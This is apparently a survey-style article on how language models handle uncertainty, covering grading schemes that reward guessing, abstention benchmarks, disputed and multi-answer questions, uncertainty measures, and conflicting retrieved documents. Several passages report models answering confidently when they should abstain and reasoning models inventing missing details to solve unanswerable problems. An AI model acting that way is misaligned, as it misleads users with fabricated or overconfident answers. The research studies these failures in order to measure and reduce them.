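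*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that, after preference training, repeated samples all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions. Liu found that training on demonstrations preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, which differs from the pattern in Olmo's Think version. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers from 105 models and found that the narrowing also occurs across models. But collapse is not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than their target on some datasets.

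An assistant that always answers with year A may still be able to describe the disagreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that such models can describe a distribution in words but don't reproduce it in their repeated answers. A user who wants to know how the sources are split is therefore better off asking about the split than asking the same question many times.

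### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 70 per cent chance of being right, answering earns 0.7 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. The team checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an abstention lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

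They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, but an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. The model that is 70 per cent sure now expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, and does better by abstaining. At 80 per cent it would expect 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the first model would expect 0.1 and should guess.)

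Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a hidden penalty forces developers to guess how cautious a model should be. With a stated threshold, one model could do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. They also want the change made to established benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

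### Objections to the grading argument

Benchmark grading can affect a model's behaviour only if developers optimise for it. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but developers choose methods and decide which models to release partly on benchmark scores. Training with right-or-wrong rewards applies the same scoring directly to the model. *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tested models that handle several kinds of media, found that such rewards improved answers to answerable questions but made models less likely to abstain.

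Grading can't be the only cause of confident errors. In Tülu 3, they had already increased tenfold after DPO, before the final stage introduced rewards for verified answers. A better benchmark alone would not remove the effects of demonstrations that give only one answer or of unlimited margins.

The proposal also relies on a model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.75 does not prevent a wrong answer to which the model assigns a confidence of 0.95. Huang and colleagues tested five remedies applied when models answer questions, including a prompt to say "I do not know" when unsure. None removed more than about 8 per cent of confident errors while keeping at least 97 per cent of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues could reply that these models were never trained with a penalty for wrong answers, and that such training might have made them better at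 recognising their errors.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Penalties for wrong answers also depend on graders that can detect errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had Qwen3-14B use a general marking scheme to grade pairs of medical answers, one correct and one hallucinated. The model scored the hallucinated answer higher in 16 per cent of easy pairs and 22 per cent of medium ones, and scored the two equally in many others.

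Some newer benchmarks penalise errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched one that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer from retrieved documents and deducts 4 points for an error, which raises the threshold to 0.8. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures their usual caution rather than their ability to follow a stated threshold. It is harder to establish whether AI developers train with such penalties, because they seldom publish their reward functions.

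### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and to score that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and q is the stated confidence. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right, saying 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true chance. The model never gains by withholding its answer, but it does gain by admitting doubt.

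*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward for correct samples that agree with other samples for the same question, and for incorrect samples that disagree, without requiring a stated confidence. This relies on correct answers forming one group and wrong answers being scattered, which is plausible for invented birthdays but less so for a mistake that many pages have copied.

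Changes to the loss can help too. Huang and colleagues capped the margin in DPO at a limit that depends on the model's uncertainty. When they trained Mistral-7B for several passes through the data with this cap, it made roughly 1,560 confident errors, 850 (35 per cent) fewer than with ordinary DPO. For the demonstration stage, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that smoothing the training targets, so that the correct token's target is slightly below 100 per cent, reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

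These methods all rely on an answer key or on raters' choices, so none of them can make a model's confidence match the truth where the key is wrong.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, compares models on 6,000 factual questions with one accepted answer each. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

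By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured, at 57 per cent, but came third on net score with 20. The difference implies that it answered 37 per cent of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 86 per cent of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or gave a partial answer to the rest.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy. The table reconstructs their answers from the published scores, so its figures are approximate.

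| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |

Fable answers more questions correctly but makes nearly five times as many errors. It would rank first with a penalty below about half a point per error and second with a larger one. The last column applies the penalty to answers already given, and Fable might decline more often if the instructions stated the penalty.

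A model can have a low rate of errors among the questions it fails to answer correctly simply because it often refuses to answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest such rate, at 4 per cent, but it was not among the top three on net score, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate on the older version of the benchmark, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

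### What a penalty cannot reward

Threshold scoring assumes that the grader has one correct answer to compare with the model's. In the novelist example, a model that is 70 per cent sure of year A should abstain when the threshold is 75 per cent. It could instead reply that most sources give A, about a fifth give B, and the civil register supports B. This reply is more useful than abstaining, but the scheme has no separate score for it. A grader might treat it as an abstention and give it 0, or take A as the answer and mark it right or wrong.

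Suppose a user asks when *The Office* ended without saying whether they mean the British or the American series. The model has learned both dates and assigns equal probability to each reading. If the answer key contains only one date, answering with a single date has a 50 per cent chance of matching it. At a threshold of 0.75, the model scores best by answering "I don't know", although it could have given both dates or asked which series the user meant.

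If an answer key gave only one answer to a disputed question, such as whether capital punishment is just, the score would measure agreement with whoever wrote the key. A model would score best by repeating the writer's view if it could predict it, and by not answering if it was unsure. Kalai and colleagues call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", and they mention hedging and clarifying questions as other ways to express uncertainty. A key could list "the sources disagree" as the correct answer, but someone would first have to decide which questions are disputed and what a fair account of each dispute contains.

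## How released models handle ambiguous and disputed questions

To test how models handle disputed questions, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) built part of *DYNAMICQA* from disagreements between Wikipedia editors. They searched the edit histories of articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial for reversions, in which one editor changes a passage and the next changes it back. If the two versions differed by a single replacement, the rival wordings became the two possible answers to a question. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026), a later study of the dataset, gives the example of which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most.

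Editors also revert vandalism, so the team discarded edits by anonymous users. They removed near-synonyms too, and annotators checked the rest. The annotators agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even people find it hard to tell which questions belong in the set. The final set has 694 questions. A reversion shows only that two editors disagreed, and good records might settle some of these questions.

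### Changing a model's answer with a document

The dataset also contains 2,500 static facts and 2,495 changing ones. Marjanović's team called a fact changing if editors had altered its entry in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, more than once, and static if they had never altered it. The team asked the chat versions of three open models, each with 7 billion parameters, every question first alone and then with a passage that supported a particular answer. For static and changing facts, one passage was genuine and the other named a similar but wrong person or thing. For disputed facts, the passages were the editors' rival versions.

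The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model first gave a different answer from the passage's, then either switched to the passage's answer (persuaded) or kept its own (stubborn).

| Type of fact | Persuaded: Llama-2 | Persuaded: Mistral | Persuaded: Qwen2 | Stubborn: Llama-2 | Stubborn: Mistral | Stubborn: Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 78.4 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
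| Changing | 61.0 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Disputed | 63.8 | 62.5 | 59.5 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Contrary evidence changed all three models' answers most readily on static facts. This surprised the researchers, because static facts should need correcting least. Their explanation is that competing answers stored in a model make its answers harder to change. But without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13 per cent of the questions about static and changing facts correctly. They had probably never learned most of these facts, so they couldn't have stored competing answers for them.

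The labels are also doubtful. The team labeled facts as "changing" based on the number of edits, and *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* points out that many of them never changed. Another dataset, MuLan, had led its makers to conclude the opposite, that changing facts are easier to update than static ones. Both groups tested only 7-billion-parameter models, which developers have since replaced, so it remains unclear whether changing facts resist correction.

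Marjanović and colleagues also conclude that models show more internal conflict on changing and disputed facts, but their measurements are mixed. They used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It was higher for disputed facts than for static facts in Llama-2 and Mistral but not in Qwen2, and higher for changing facts than for static facts in Mistral and Qwen2 but not in Llama-2. Semantic entropy also did not predict how far a passage would shift a model's answers. For Llama-2 on changing facts, the correlation was 0.003. The number of edits had a stronger but still weak correlation of −0.27.

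### Questions a model should not answer outright

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that call for something other than a direct answer, and sorts them into six groups.

| Group | Why a direct answer would be wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No documented, commonly agreed answer exists |
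| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the training text ended |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience |
| Underspecified context | The background leaves out a necessary detail |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user is asking |

A question is missing context if, for example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could abstain by saying it doesn't know, asking for the weight or answering only part of the question. The main measure was how often the model abstained on such questions. A small language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and it was right on only 88 per cent of a human-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little.

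Models' scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer to close to zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average, but no model led on every dataset. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

The leading models handled only one group of questions well, those with unknown answers. The training text may explain this. Writers often state that nobody knows the answer to a famous open question, so a model can learn to produce that statement. They rarely publish a dosage problem without the patient's weight and then point out that it is missing.

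The stale questions came from FreshQA, a dataset of questions about current facts, and had answers that changed after the models' training text ended. On this dataset, models that were more accurate on the answerable questions tended to abstain less on the stale ones. Since no model could have read about these changes in training, it would have to recognise the type of question whose answer tends to change in order to abstain.

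Kirichenko's team also tested the successive versions of Tülu 3, the model in which Huang and colleagues found confident errors rising at every stage of post-training. Abstention improved in most groups of questions after training on demonstrations and preferences. It fell sharply on questions with underspecified context after the demonstrations, possibly because few of them included such questions. The final stage, which rewarded verified answers, made abstention worse. A model can therefore become more willing to abstain on some kinds of question while becoming more overconfident about ordinary trivia.

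### What reasoning training does

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The models in each pair had the same pretraining, so the comparison largely isolates the effect of the extra training. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average.

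The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. The researchers had made many of these problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem. Some models may have memorized the original problems, since the source benchmarks are public, but that would not explain the similar drop on other subjects.

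Letting s1.1 reason for up to about 4,000 tokens instead of 500 raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The same test on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The written reasoning expressed doubt more often than the final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can to some extent detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to act on it. Kirichenko's team suspect that rewarding correct answers biases the models towards definite answers, much as right-or-wrong grading does. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them much more likely to abstain when they should have answered. At least part of the problem is therefore the models' default behaviour.

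All the models in this test date from early 2025 or before. Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer on AA-Omniscience, but each of its questions has one accepted answer, so those results don't show whether a model would notice a missing detail or a disputed premise.

### One territory, several languages

Writers in different languages may disagree about which country a piece of land belongs to. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a test of whether a model's answer depends on the language of the question. For each of 251 disputed territories, the model has to choose between the claimants in a multiple-choice question. Each question appears in every claimant's language and in English, for a total of 726 questions.

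A model that matches the frequencies in its training text could answer the same question differently in different languages. Suppose 95 per cent of the relevant pages in country X's language assign a disputed territory to X, and 95 per cent of those in country Y's language assign it to Y. The model would name X in about 19 of 20 answers in the first language and Y in about 19 of 20 in the second, so readers of either language would learn little about the dispute by repeating the question. Real models may carry some facts from one language to another, which would weaken the effect.

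*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama3-8B on BorderLines, with retrieved documents added to the prompts. Its measures included how often the English answer named the country that controls the territory, and how often the answers in three languages all did so. A method that weighs opposing arguments raised GPT-4o's agreement by 15 and 19.6 per cent compared with ordinary retrieval. This suggests that supplying documents alone leaves many inconsistencies. But a model scores well on these measures by naming whichever country is in control, so it could improve its score without describing the dispute any better.

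### Separating disagreement from spread

For a user, it would help if a model's uncertainty revealed why it was uncertain. A common approach compares several models. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be their answer distributions, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + mutual information

The left-hand side is the total entropy. The expected entropy is the average of the models' separate entropies and measures how uncertain the individual models are. The mutual information is the remainder and measures how much the models disagree with each other. In the table, two models choose between answers A and B, and entropy is in nats.

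| Probability of A in each model | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Researchers usually take expected entropy as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If every model splits evenly between two answers, the training text probably contains both, but if each model consistently gives a different answer, at least one of them has probably learned something wrong. The last row also applies to a single model that answers the territorial question in two languages, if each language is treated as a separate model. Comparing the answers across languages would then reveal a dispute that repeated sampling in either language would mostly miss.

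Agreement between models is weak evidence of truth, because developers train different models on much of the same text. If several models give the same wrong answer because it was widely copied in that text, their agreement provides no information about whether the answer is correct.

The calculation needs probabilities for answers, but a model can word one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. The method samples several responses and groups those that mean the same, using a second model to check whether each response implies the other. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities. Suppose ten responses about the novelist are all worded differently, but seven give year A, two give B and one gives C. If each response counts equally, the entropy is 2.30 nats before grouping and 0.80 afterwards.

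Ten responses can form at most ten groups, so this version of the measure can't exceed 2.30. Marjanović and colleagues also drew ten responses but reported averages between 10 and 19. Their formula averages the negative logarithm of each group's raw probability, and this average also rises when answers are longer. Differences in length between types of answer could therefore explain some of the small differences in entropy they reported.

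Semantic entropy gives one number for all causes of variation in a model's answers. Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting in 2024 to detect when a model lacks knowledge, even if a question has several correct answers. The method samples an answer, includes it in a new prompt and asks the question again. If the model has learned two correct answers, its second answer should not depend on the first. If it is guessing, it should tend to repeat the answer in the prompt. In an ideal two-answer case, the mutual information between the first and second answers is 0 for a model that has learned both answers and 0.69 nats for one that always repeats its first answer.

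*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption about models unrealistic. Other researchers have found that a coherent passage in the prompt can change a model's answer even when the passage contradicts what the model has learned. A change of answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

### Testing the measures against counted answers

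To test such measures properly, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several correct answers and a reference distribution for each. They started with two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA (about half of AmbigQA's questions have more than one answer). They searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained a question's key words and one of its answers, and used another model to check that each passage stated the fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives a reference distribution of 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. They obtained distributions for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions.

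They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference distribution and the model's distribution over answers. If Wikipedia is taken as a proxy for the training text, this divergence is the part of the training loss that falls to zero when the model's answer probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A useful measure of uncertainty should be high when this divergence is large.

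The team tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by the size of the gap, where 0.5 is chance. The team used TriviaQA for comparison because its questions have only one answer. The ranges are across models, except for mutual information, where they are across two groups of three models.

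| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Mutual information between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every measure was much less useful when questions had several answers. Iterative prompting did no better than semantic entropy, though Yadkori's group had designed it for such questions. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures were higher for models closer to the reference, when they should have been lower.

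High entropy in a model's answers guarantees a large gap only if the question has one correct answer. In that case, a model that splits evenly between two answers gives the correct one a probability of at most 50 per cent, so its gap is at least 0.69 nats. If two answers may be correct, the same split could match the reference exactly and have a gap of zero. Tomov and his co-authors prove that, for any answer distribution, one possible reference makes the gap zero and another makes it at least ln K, where K is the number of possible answers. No calculation based on the model's distribution alone can determine which reference applies.

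Mutual information has the same weakness. If three models each assign all their probability to a different answer, their mutual information is the highest possible, yet their average prediction matches the text perfectly when the text is evenly divided among those answers. The proofs don't cover measures based on a model's activations, so the evidence for those measures is only experimental.

The problem was worse in larger models. On MAQA, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for Gemma 3 with a billion parameters and 0.52 with 27 billion. The smallest model often didn't know any correct answer and its guesses varied widely, so its high entropy indicated ignorance. The larger one knew more of the answers, and some of its variation came from giving different correct answers. Instruction-tuned models had a different problem, which was that their entropy fell to zero on most questions, even those with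 several answers. This fits the loss of variety that other studies have found after post-training.

### What the reference distributions leave out

The low scores depend partly on what Tomov's team counted as an error. A user who asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen* would be satisfied with "Elsa" every time. Under the team's definition, a model that always gives this answer has a gap of about 0.9 nats, because it never names Anna. Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often as Anna, so a model that matched the reference would name Elsa two-thirds of the time. That is a reasonable target for text prediction, but much less so for an assistant.

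Wikipedia is also only part of any model's training text. When the researchers took their counts from the RedPajama and Pile corpora instead, the distributions were similar and the measures did about as badly. They also allowed for error in the counts, which lowered the scores slightly. These checks make it unlikely that the choice of corpus caused the result. However, the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model would converge on the counted distribution with unlimited training.

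The datasets contain only answers that annotators accepted as correct, and the team dropped any question with an answer that had no matching passages. The study therefore covers questions with several correct answers that appear at different frequencies. It doesn't cover a novelist with one true birth year and two false ones, or two countries that claim the same island. If the novelist's 70/20/10 split were the reference and B were her true birth year, a model that had learned the truth and always answered B would have a large gap between its answers and the reference.

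### Several right answers and unclear questions

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoided reference distributions by using three versions of each question. The first had a single answer. The second accepted any one of several answers, for example by asking for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third left out a detail, so the right response was to ask for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the versions and people checked them, which left 539 sets of three. The team tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

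Questions with several correct answers made models look too uncertain. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers, each has a probability of 1/N and a negative log-probability of ln N. For four answers this is 1.39 nats, even if the model knows all four. Unclear questions instead made models look too certain. The models almost never asked for clarification, and usually settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently. They were less uncertain on these questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

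The team compared the measures by rejecting the most uncertain answers first and tracking how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random. Semantic entropy averaged 0.59 on questions with one answer, 0.43 on those with several, and 0.44 on a mixture of single-answer and unclear questions. The corresponding scores for confidence that the model stated in words were 0.61, 0.26, and 0.42.

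Results varied widely between the models in those averages. GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.86 on questions with one answer and stayed fairly high on questions with several, where the score for the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell sharply. On the mixture that included unclear questions, however, stated confidence was the best measure for both that Llama model and Qwen. Some models can therefore detect that a question is unclear, even if they answer it anyway.

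Goloburda and colleagues used larger models and a different definition of error, and confirmed Tomov's finding that these measures work best when every question has one answer. They didn't test reasoning models, which might detect an ambiguity while working through a question. A high score could mean that the model hasn't learned the answer or has learned several, and a low score could mean that it has learned the answer or has missed another meaning of the question.

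### Conflicting documents in the prompt

Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents can supply a missing or newer fact, but they may contradict each other. The model can then use the text of both sides when it answers, whereas a conflict in its training text remains only as the probabilities it assigns to competing answers.

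*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 items, each with a yes-or-no question about health and two documents, one supporting each answer. The items cover 81 different questions, and no document appears twice. Scientific evidence determined the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from four models. Meditron3-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training.

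| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Correct only | 97.5 | 95.5 | 70.0 | 91.1 |
| Incorrect only | 64.5 | 42.3 | 37.8 | 60.8 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5 | 83.3 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 79.8 |

A single incorrect document greatly reduced accuracy, but the models had been instructed to answer from the documents, so a model that repeated the error was following instructions. When both documents were present, GPT-4o was 13 points more accurate if the correct one came first. Medical training helped Llama use correct documents and resist incorrect ones. "No" was the right answer in 73.5 per cent of cases, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B in every condition with documents. The models also had to answer "yes"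 or "no", so they could not report that the documents disagreed.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since had successors. Its dataset has 5,781 examples with two or more conflicting pieces of evidence. Where one answer was correct, these three models scored 62 to 68 per cent when the evidence came from different dates, 39 to 62 per cent when the conflict came from misinformation, and 42 to 44 per cent when it came from faulty reasoning. GPT-5 scored highest on misinformation, but it had written some of the misleading evidence, which may have helped it.

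Other examples had no single correct answer, such as articles with different political views or documents about people who share a name. For these, the model had to summarise every side. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each document contributed to the summary and scored the imbalance from 0, for equal shares, to 100, for total reliance on one document. On differing viewpoints, the three models scored between 30 and 34. With two documents, a score of 30 would mean shares of 65 and 35 per cent. The estimates came from a separate small model and agreed only moderately with human judgements of balance.

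Order also mattered in Llama-3.1-8B's summaries about people who share a name, where the first document accounted for 69 per cent of the content on average. The model's activations reflected the conflict between documents, so the imbalance seems to arise when the model selects what to use. Yang's team made the summaries more balanced by shifting the activations towards the average of those that each document produced alone. This also improved accuracy on questions with one correct answer. Because the method gives every document the same weight, it can correct for the order of the documents but not for differences in their reliability.
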